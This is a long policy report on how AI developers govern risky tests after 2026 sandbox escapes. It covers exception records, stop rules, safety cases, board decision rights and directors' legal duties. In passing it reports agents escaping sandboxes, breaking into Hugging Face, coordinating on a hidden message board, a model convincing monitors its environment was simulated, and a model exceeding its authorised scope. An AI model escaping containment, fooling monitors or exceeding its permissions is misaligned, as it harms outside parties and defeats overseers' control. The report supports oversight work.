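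When Anthropic tested its monitors against its own incidents, it found that a set of monitors that review transcripts, including the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Adding more monitors that read the same reasoning might well not have helped, since they could share the same weakness. A firewall would have been unaffected because it blocks connections without using the model's reasoning.

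Other weaknesses are less obvious. Two firewalls may accept the same administrator's password, or one engineer may have configured both from the same mistaken diagram. The sandbox and the alarm may run on the same computer, so an agent that takes over the computer can disable both. A reviewer can look for such links by asking which single mistake, person, supplier or password could make two layers fail together. Engineers can then switch off one layer in a test without dangerous models and see whether the others still work.

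Testing cannot directly establish a failure rate as low as 1 in a million. If 3,000 independent challenges produce no complete failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. Supporting 1 in a million would take about three million challenges without a complete failure. Anyone who gives a board the smaller number has almost certainly multiplied the failure rates of separate layers, which assumes that the layers fail independently. This is the assumption the board most needs to question. It is less safe with capable agents than with machine parts, because an agent skilled enough to beat one layer is more likely to beat the next.

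### An exception record

An exception is a recorded, time-limited permission to operate without a required guardrail. Recording it requires someone to state what the company is giving up and what it is getting in return. The table shows an example for a fictional developer that wants to know whether an unreleased model can exploit software flaws.

| Field | What it has to settle | Entry for the invented test |
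|---|---|---|
| Guardrail removed | Exactly what is off, and for which model and tasks | The classifier that blocks hacking requests, for one model version on 200 named tasks. Logging and monitoring stay on. |
| Reason | Why the test needs this, and what decision depends on the result | In a trial the classifier blocked 91 percent of attempts, so the score meant little. The result will decide which of two sets of safeguards the product gets. |
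| Approver | One person who answers for the decision | A named executive outside the research team |
| Replacement controls | What covers the gap, who checked it and when | No internet route from the sandbox. A separate firewall run by another team. A live blocker for escape attempts. Software packages copied in beforehand. Security staff tested all four on March 9. |
| Stop conditions | Events that end the test without a debate | Any connection attempt to an unlisted address, any message between agents, a monitor offline for five minutes, or an alert unanswered for 30 |
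| Expiry | When the permission ends by itself | After 2,000 runs or at 6 p.m. on March 12, whichever comes first |

An entry is useful only if it is specific. "Cyber safeguards reduced for evaluation purposes" would fit almost any test, and an engineer could read it as permission to turn off the monitors too. The reason should name the decision that the test result will inform, because a test that can't affect any decision is hard to justify at any level of risk.

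The stop conditions deserve the most debate before the test, so that no one argues about whether to stop once it is running. Some will trigger false alarms. For example, an agent may contact an unlisted address because a software package is checking for updates, and the developer will lose several hours of work. Stopping is usually worth the lost time. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for longer.

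Where possible, software should enforce the record. It can switch the classifier back on at the expiry time and prevent the model from starting without the listed controls. Anthropic is building something similar to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

The practices that Anthropic now expects of outside testers would fill in much of the replacement-controls field. Before every evaluation, the tester checks the sandbox's configuration, then has the model try to escape and tells it to stop and report if it succeeds. This attempt takes place under close human supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that each task is solvable in principle.

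Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which is false if someone leaves a connection open. In the 2026 incidents, that false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

These are requests to partners, and their effect depends on how well Anthropic checks compliance. The incidents happened in a partner's environment, so a developer's record for an outside test should name the person at the partner who verified the controls and include the evidence.

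### How airlines fly with broken equipment

Airlines face a similar problem when something on an aircraft stops working. They use a minimum equipment list, which states what may be out of order on a flight and under what conditions. With the list, they don't have to ground the aircraft for every fault or leave the choice to a crew with passengers waiting. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and an airline's own list can be stricter but not looser.

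Each item has its own conditions. An airliner with one of its two air-conditioning units broken, for example, may have to fly at a lower altitude. Most items also have a repair deadline, and the standard periods in the United States are 3, 10 and 120 days. Any equipment that affects safety and is not on the list has to work. The captain can still refuse an aircraft that meets every condition.

An AI developer could copy much of this. It could list in advance, when no research deadline is pressing, which guardrails staff may switch off, what must replace each one and for how long. Any guardrail not on the list would stay on. The person approving a particular test would then check that it meets conditions other people had set. The repair deadlines also suggest a way to stop exceptions from becoming routine.

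However, the airline's list rests on decades of evidence about how parts fail. An agent, unlike an aircraft part, may also search for guardrails that are turned off. Two exceptions that are harmless separately could be dangerous together, such as one that allows agents to share files and another that turns off the monitoring of those files. Airlines check for bad combinations too, but a developer has much less experience to draw on and would need to limit the number of exceptions open at once.

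### New containment rules

OpenAI drew the same lesson about independence from the July break-in. Its technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, and compensating controls against attacks on the controls themselves. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer, behind two separate layers of network isolation. One layer belongs to the sandbox and the other to the wider cluster of computers. An agent that takes over its sandbox should therefore still meet a barrier it cannot change from inside.

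OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if the people on call do not answer an alert quickly. Its wider monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that leaves this substantial cost out of its research budget will be tempted to cut back on monitoring later.

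Anthropic began much of its security work before the July disclosures. In April it put hardening its defences ahead of other work, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. It also froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. Those evaluations ran on someone else's computers and kept the older protection.

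Training needs some different controls from testing. In a test, an escape blocker only has to stop escapes, but in training it can also teach the model to avoid the blocker. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its blocker so as not to create that incentive. It kept some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand.

The new rules did not prevent another escape at OpenAI. In September an internal research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that reinforcement learning restarted on October 1 with no internet access for frontier models, the most advanced ones. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new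 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It is better for invited researchers to find vulnerabilities than for a model to find them, but the finding means that training had restarted with these vulnerabilities still in place.

By November, OpenAI had turned the ban into a general position. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to customers. The company says it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring early in training, when it knows less about a model's behaviour. The same approach suits reduced-safeguard tests, since many take place before anyone knows whether the model can be trusted.

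### Safety cases before training

A safety case applies the reasoning behind an exception record to a whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For an AI developer, the main change would be that the team that wants a training run has to show that it is safe enough, rather than a worried employee having to show that it is dangerous.

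On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the use of finished models.

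The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜's Chinese-language news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team would have to respond. The run would pause automatically if a priority alert went unanswered or if someone discovered a flaw that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and the developer would keep agents' records in a form that nobody can alter.

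The dissent is probably the most useful of these ideas, because people who want to start a run will naturally emphasise the reasons for it. It would have been valuable before the July test, when a sceptic could have asked what the software service could reach. A dissent can still become a formality if its author has two days to read the case and no time to run tests.

Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would be far ahead of present practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its reliance on listing risks, since no list is complete. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even when a control blocks it. This would be an easy improvement, because a blocked attempt reveals something about the model without harming outsiders, while a company that counts only successful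 escapes will learn from them too late.

OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases, so the idea is now somewhat more than a proposal. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, suggested an industry-wide version. OpenAI and its competitors would show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

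The plan would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Until outsiders can verify such figures, each developer would itself report whether it had reached the level at which it must prove its safeguards.

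## Who approves and who can stop: decision rights from the research team to the board

A safety case or an exception record needs someone with the authority to reject it. A decision right is the power of a named person or body to approve, refuse or stop something. It is still unclear who had the right to overrule OpenAI's on-call staff when they advised on June 27 that a hacking test could continue.

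### Five decisions and four possible deciders

A company that trains or uses AI agents makes five decisions repeatedly: setting an objective, accepting a benchmark score as the threshold for release, removing a guardrail, stopping a run and restarting one. The research team, an internal safety group, the chief executive or the board could make any of them. The table shows a rough judgement of how well each would make these decisions at a large developer.

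| Decision | Research team | Internal safety group | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set an objective | Fast, and knows what a model can learn, but judges its own idea | Takes days, and may spot dangerous side effects | Fast, and can weigh it against the rest of the business | Takes weeks, and can judge the aim but rarely the reward |
| Accept a benchmark as a release threshold | Knows the test's faults, but wants to pass it | Knows enough to challenge the test, and has less at stake in the launch | Fast, but under the most pressure to launch | Less tied to the launch, but needs others to explain the score |
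| Remove a guardrail | Takes minutes, and knows why the test needs it, but wants the result | Takes hours or days, and can check the replacement | Takes a day or so, and seldom knows the details | Takes days or weeks, and can ask why outsiders should bear the risk |
| Stop a run | Takes minutes, but loses its own work | Takes minutes if someone is on call | Takes hours, because someone has to explain the problem first | Far too slow |
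| Restart a run | Knows what it repaired, but wants to resume | Can test the repair | Fast, but feels the cost of waiting | Slow, though waiting rarely harms outsiders |

Only the decision to stop is urgent. Taking an extra week to approve an objective or a restart costs money, but a week's delay in stopping the July test let the agents keep their administrator access. A company can therefore let whoever is quickest stop a run and leave the other decisions to people with more independence. It should also separate the decision to restart from the decision to stop, because responders will hesitate to stop a run if they then have to justify every hour until it resumes.

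Knowledge is harder to combine with independence. The people who understand a training run best are usually its designers, while the directors with the least stake in its success may not know basic technical terms such as "reward". An internal safety group is a compromise, and how well it works depends mostly on whom it reports to and whether anyone can ignore it.

### OpenAI's advisers, executives and directors

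OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out the company's approval process for dangerous models. The Safety Advisory Group approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI says the group can recommend anything from launching a model to testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

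*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes two more provisions, which let the board reverse a decision or order a different course and let the leadership make decisions without the advisory group. The group therefore advises but cannot veto a launch. The directors may hold an executive accountable for going ahead without the group, but only if they know it happened.

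In July 2026 OpenAI also placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, whose job covers both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety engineers would now have an earlier say in decisions about models and launches. They will probably know more, but their head now reports to someone who also answers for research progress. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

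The directors gained a firmer position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for commitments. The central commitment, Fortune (2025) reported, is that decisions about safety and security come before financial considerations.

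Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who consider the restructuring a loss for the public, reviewed the agreements clause by clause. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee is now part of the nonprofit's board and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, even by halting a model's release. In February, OpenAI (2025) had described a power to delay releases, but the agreements made it a commitment to two public authorities. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's board meetings. The other directors sit on both boards.

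Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports, but the public does not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long.

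A power to halt releases would have done little about the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage. The committee also oversees safety practices during development, and might be able to demand changes to a test. This is unclear because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". It also has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier sandbox failures.

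Not For Private Gain found no public sign by September that the nonprofit employed anyone to help its part-time directors with this oversight. Without staff, the committee must rely largely on what the corporation chooses to show it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee's role.

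### A study of twelve developers

Most other developers give their directors a smaller role on paper. In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Scores run from 0 percent for a practice the framework does not mention to 100 percent for an exemplary one. One researcher made the initial assessments of governance, another made the rest, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores.

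OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90 percent on oversight by a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Naver did well on this measure because its framework leaves final decisions to the board or its risk management committee. Yet Naver's overall score was 10 percent, the second lowest of the twelve. A board can have final authority at a company that has hardly defined the tests and safeguards directors would need to use that authority well.

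Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Seven, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit, and none scored above 50 percent for having people whose job is to challenge management. Most frameworks therefore contain much more detail about how executives will make decisions than about who could challenge those decisions.

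These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document would score lower than one that ignores its detailed document. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results it had promised. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Still, if a framework does not mention the board, outsiders have little reason to assume that the board decides anything.

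Anthropic's 25 percent reflects that its directors are informed about individual models but do not appear to approve them. The study assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which reports on a model's abilities and safeguards go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. The officer, an executive, approves relevant training and release decisions and checks that the policy has enough resources. The board receives the reports and approves changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, gives its views on policy changes and learns of a release decision before the release.

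Anthropic was the only company with a clear second body of this kind, and the only one to score above 25 percent for having an executive in charge of AI risk. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that executive makes decisions or checks them. An officer who approves a training run can't easily review it independently. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff report breaches anonymously to the officer and sending complaints about the officer to a director.

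In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with version 3, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page describes as a comprehensive rewrite built on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, and they credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. Their scores do not cover version 3, so the 25 percent and the roles behind it may be out of date.

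Google DeepMind wrote that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to its framework, so an outsider cannot tell whether any directors take part. Meta gave clearer criteria for when a model may proceed and referred to a particular leadership team. Neither scored above 10 percent for board oversight. Google DeepMind also revised its framework during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

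Microsoft is a developer, but also a very large deployer because it builds products on OpenAI's models. It was the only company in the study that clearly named the executives responsible for each risk. The company's independent internal audit also covers its framework, although it is unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only the paperwork. The framework applies to highly capable models, so it is only a rough guide to how an ordinary deployer might decide.

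The phone company with the complaints agent needs a simpler arrangement, but it still faces all five decisions. The head of customer service could set the objective and propose the success rate the agent must reach before it starts work. A manager in the risk department would have to agree to that rate and to any increase in the refund limit. Any shift supervisor could switch the agent off, and the same risk manager would approve turning it back on. The directors might see only the limits on what the agent may do to a customer and any cases where it broke them.

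OpenAI's 90 percent is also out of date, because it rests on the April 2025 framework, which does not mention that the committee has moved to the nonprofit or that it can require the corporation to reduce a risk. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. That document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and Not For Private Gain complains that it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether a model has become dangerous. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation, but staff who need to know quickly who can refuse a risky test should not have to compare two documents.

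### OpenAI's new stopping rules

OpenAI has disclosed more about its new rules for stopping work than about who approves it. The rules were announced on August 18. After a serious alert, the safety, security and research teams share the duty to pause the run unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof is on those who want to continue.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The teams then have another 30 minutes to respond, and cutting off the model takes up to 35 seconds. If everyone meets these targets, a run can continue for about an hour after detection. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took more than 30 hours after their escape to reach Hugging Face's systems, but a faster attack could be over within an hour.

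OpenAI has not explained what happens if the three teams disagree. If they do, presumably nobody has conclusively shown the alert to be false, so the run should stop. In practice, the research team may still have the most influence, because it knows the run best and can offer an innocent explanation for almost anything that happens in a hacking test.

The 35 seconds come from Control Room, a system that OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to November 9. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If someone has cancelled the job, the model produces nothing more for it. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused. A job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, though it is not clear who approves it.

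Either a researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Giving a monitoring system this power seems reasonable for research, because a person may hesitate for fear of annoying a colleague. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitor caught the September incident, in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system. This addresses a weakness from July, when staff found another copy from the prototype's family four days after they thought they had shut everything down.

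Cutting off a model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL points out that the research job may keep running without the model, and a program an agent has already launched presumably could too. OpenAI has not published how often anyone uses Control Room or how many stops were unnecessary. A year with no stops could mean that the research went well or that staff were afraid to interrupt it.

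The company has been vaguer about restarting jobs. After the July incident it reviewed its paused jobs one at a time and gave priority to moving safety research into the new, more secure environments. Glaese said that teams could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is encouraging from an executive who is also responsible for research, but how strict the requirements are in practice depends on who decides whether a job has met them. OpenAI promised in August to clarify who holds that authority, but it does not appear to have published the answer.

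### Who decided on Astra

On August 7, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires the company to halt development at that level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra, described new controls on August 18 and restarted its largest training run on August 28. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Two days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before wider access. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

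Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had not updated the framework first and so was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. OpenAI could fairly read the rule as requiring specified safeguards but no particular document, and could answer that it had specified them by the time training resumed. But the advisory group and the committee need a standard for judging the executives' decision, and almost any decision can pass if executives write that standard while deciding whether a model meets it.

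OpenAI has published many of the safeguards and the dates of these steps. It doesn't appear to have disclosed what the advisory group recommended on the release, which executive made the decision, or whether the committee asked for any changes.

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had held the model back, that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees those determinations. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the group saw this decision.

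Holding the model back was probably the right decision, but outsiders can learn little from it about the company's checks. The directors on the committee may have overruled executives who wanted to launch, or the executives may have chosen to delay on their own. In the second case, the executives used good judgement, but nobody outside knows what the committee would have done if they had decided to launch. OpenAI has some reason for discretion, since advisers may be less frank if they expect the public to read their dissent. It could still publish which body made each decision, and when, without revealing that dissent.

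### Should a board approve a technical goal?

Some technical goals involve decisions that affect other people, which is the best reason to require board approval for them. For example, a company that adopts a plan to train a hacking model to work for three days without human help has accepted that if the agent goes wrong, it will keep doing so. Directors do not need to understand the training to ask whether the company should build such a model and what would contain it. They can also refuse the chief executive, which almost nobody else in the company can do.

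The main argument against board approval is that directors often know too little to judge a target. Few who saw a target of 85 percent on ExploitGym would realise that an honest agent might be unable to get beyond 78 percent. They would depend on management to explain the number, and their approval would shield the managers who proposed it. Approval would also make the target harder to change. Engineers who found a fault in the benchmark would have to wait for the next board meeting or keep working towards a bad target, and directors may be reluctant to admit that a target they approved was a mistake.

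These objections are convincing when the goal is a score, but much weaker when directors decide what a score allows the company to do. A board could rule that the company will not release a model able to break into well-defended businesses until people outside the research team show that its safeguards stop skilled attackers. Management would then choose the benchmark and revise it when necessary.

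The directors should still decide one kind of scoring change, when management wants to loosen a release threshold that a model has failed. The people proposing the change may be right that the test was faulty, but they already know which result they need, so someone with less at stake in the launch should decide.

### A workable split

The table shows one way a developer can divide these decisions. The board acts through a committee of directors, which the White House Accord of September 2026 also calls for.

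| Decision | Who approves | Who can refuse or reverse it | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an objective | A named executive | The safety group, unless the chief executive overrules it in writing | Sets the limits that every objective must respect |
| Accept a benchmark as a release threshold | The chief executive, with written advice from the safety group, before anyone sees the results | The board committee | Approves any loosening after a model has failed |
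| Remove a guardrail in an ordinary case | A named executive outside the research team | The safety group | Reads a list every quarter |
| Remove a guardrail in the gravest class | The board committee, after the chief executive and the safety group have agreed | The full board | Approves the exception before the run begins |
| Stop a run | Nobody needs to approve. Any responder or monitoring system can stop it. | Nobody, except through the restart procedure | Hears of serious stops within a day |
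| Restart a run | A named executive, with the safety group's written agreement | The board committee | Must agree first if the run harmed outsiders or needed its approval to begin |

Directors can review only a small number of exceptions. If a developer ran 400 reduced-safeguard tests a year and its committee met eight times, the committee would have 50 tests to consider at each meeting, which would take 12.5 hours at 15 minutes per test. If only the most serious class went to the committee, and 12 of the 400 tests fell into it, the committee would see one or two per meeting and could examine the exception record for each.

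A lot depends on how the company defines that class. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that. A company that sent its directors only tests it expected to be that dangerous might never have shown them the July test.

A better rule would send an exception to the committee if the missing guardrail protects people outside the company and the model is either at the top danger level or has unmeasured abilities. The July prototype would have qualified because its abilities had not been measured. The first hacking test of every new model would also qualify, which is inconvenient, but the committee could approve one set of conditions for several similar tests. It would rarely have to hurry, since a test can usually wait a week.

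Responders should be able to stop any research run because a mistaken stop is usually cheap. Suppose that a stop costs $50,000 in lost work, that a break-in would cost $20 million, and that stopping in time would prevent it. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is higher than:

50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

A responder who is 99 percent sure that an alert is harmless should therefore still stop the run. The calculation is different for a product that customers rely on. Switching off an agent that answers emergency calls could hurt people, so responders there may need a way to restrict what the agent can do while a person takes over.

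Staff will not use this power if they expect to be penalized for a false alarm. The company should tell them in advance that an honest mistake will not count against them. It should also not let the chief executive undo a stop alone. An executive who disagrees with a stop can ask the safety group for a quick restart, which it may well grant the same afternoon.

The weakest point of this arrangement is that management decides which exceptions are ordinary. An executive in a hurry has a reason to classify a dangerous test as ordinary, because ordinary exceptions never reach the directors. The safety group should be able to send any exception to the board committee without the chief executive's consent, and the committee needs at least one technical adviser who does not report to management.

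## What law and public commitments require of directors

Company law requires directors to make an honest attempt to learn about serious risks, but no general law requires a board to approve hacking tests or read a list of exceptions. Newer AI laws require the developers of the most powerful models to write down how they manage some of those risks and, in Europe, who is responsible for them.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

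OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines their directors' duties. The duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million in penalties and repayments over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented the illegal payments. The judge approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need.

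Delaware's Supreme Court turned this into a test in Stone v. Ritter (2006). Directors can breach the duty in either of two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
- They set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so they do not learn of problems that need their attention.

Either way, the shareholders must show more than carelessness. They must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, which matters because a Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. The bank in Stone had paid $50 million after failing to report suspicious transactions, but the shareholders lost because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the system's failure did not prove bad faith.

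In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder claim to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell after three people died from listeria in the company's products. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, did not regularly discuss it, and did not require managers to report bad test results to the board. Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections, but the court did not count these as board oversight. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made little besides ice cream.

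The Boeing case (2021) involved both kinds of breach. Two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, found it plausible that the board had no real system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and then ignored that crash as a warning, treating it mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million without a trial.

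In McDonald's (2023), the same court held that executives also owe a duty of oversight within the areas they run. They must gather information and report serious problems upwards. The claim concerned a head of human resources who had allegedly ignored sexual harassment. A few weeks later the judge dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings with new policies, training and outside advice.

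The judge in Caremark called oversight liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and most oversight claims fail early. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so they usually have to show first, with specific facts, that the board can't judge the claim impartially. At that stage they may have little more than minutes and board papers.

Courts also distinguish letting a company break the law from letting it take a bad risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge thought the board's reporting on cybersecurity was poor but saw no bad faith, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break the law. That reasoning may protect an AI developer's directors less well, since SolarWinds was a victim of hacking and OpenAI's agents were the intruders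 in July. But American hacking law generally requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts against its developer's wishes.

### A board with no list, and a board that ignored one

A developer's directors would probably not breach their duty merely because they never received a list of its reduced-safeguard runs. If a committee met regularly to discuss model safety and heard about serious incidents, the company had a reporting system, though with a gap. The result could be different if no committee covered containment, the subject never appeared in the minutes, and staff had no instruction to tell the board about escapes. The developer would then look much like Blue Bell. It could hardly deny that safety was mission critical if its published policy discussed models that might kill thousands of people.

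A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that even well-governed companies may lack the minimum reporting systems for AI that the duty requires. This may be true, but the courts have set the minimum very low. The commentary adds that AI regulation gives directors no baseline for being confident they have done enough. The lack of a baseline also helps directors, because it will make it harder for shareholders to prove that they knew they were falling short.

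Suppose the directors received the list and did nothing. If it showed 400 tests, each with working replacement controls, they had no obvious reason to act, and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision to accept a risk. If it showed that agents had reached the internet in three of the tests, with the monitors off each time, and the directors asked no questions at that meeting or the next, they would be much closer to a breach, because the board's own papers would show what it had been told. The shareholders would still have to persuade a court that the directors understood the entry, and directors might not understand one that read "Unexpected use of package service".

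The directors could probably defeat the claim by asking for an explanation, commissioning an outside review or having the tests paused. The McDonald's ruling shows that the response does not have to be very good. A board is therefore in more legal danger after ignoring a clear warning than after receiving incomplete reports, which gives directors some reason not to ask for the list.

Executives may be more exposed than directors. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies shield senior officers from some claims of carelessness, but not from claims brought on the company's behalf. A research chief who restarted a test without finding out what staff had already seen could therefore face a claim of gross negligence, which is easier to prove than bad faith. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July 5 response reportedly did not know about the agents' message board. That would make bad faith hard to prove,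 but it would leave open whether they should have asked what staff had seen.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet this duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but a company in Hugging Face's position can't use the duty to make them do so.

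### Britain and Australia

British and Australian directors can be liable for carelessness alone. Section 174 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same job, and holds those with special expertise to a higher standard. A company cannot waive this duty in advance. A British director who never asked about dangerous tests could be in breach without knowing it. But the claim normally belongs to the company, and a shareholder needs a court's permission to bring it on the company's behalf, so lawsuits are uncommon.

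Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, can take directors to court and seek fines or bans. In ASIC v Healey (2011), it won against directors of the Centro property group who had relied on managers and auditors when they approved accounts that misclassified about A$2 billion of short-term debt. The court held that directors must read and understand the accounts themselves, using what they already know about the company. Accounts have special status in company law, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to a list of AI tests. But it suggests that an Australian director would get little sympathy for approving such a list unread.

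### What AI laws require inside a company

AI laws place duties on the developer rather than on individual directors. They matter to a board because courts expect directors to act on breaches of clear legal duties. The table gives the position as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer's organisation | Does it reach internal testing? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assign responsibility for severe risks at every level, including the board | Yes, for models intended for the EU market | Voluntary, but the EU can enforce the law behind it |
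| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report staff concerns to directors | Partly, through rules on internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Probably to a similar extent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo safety audits | Depends on the scope of the audit | Audits start in 2028 |
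| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Little directly, since they concern outside checkers | Not directly | New in 2026 |

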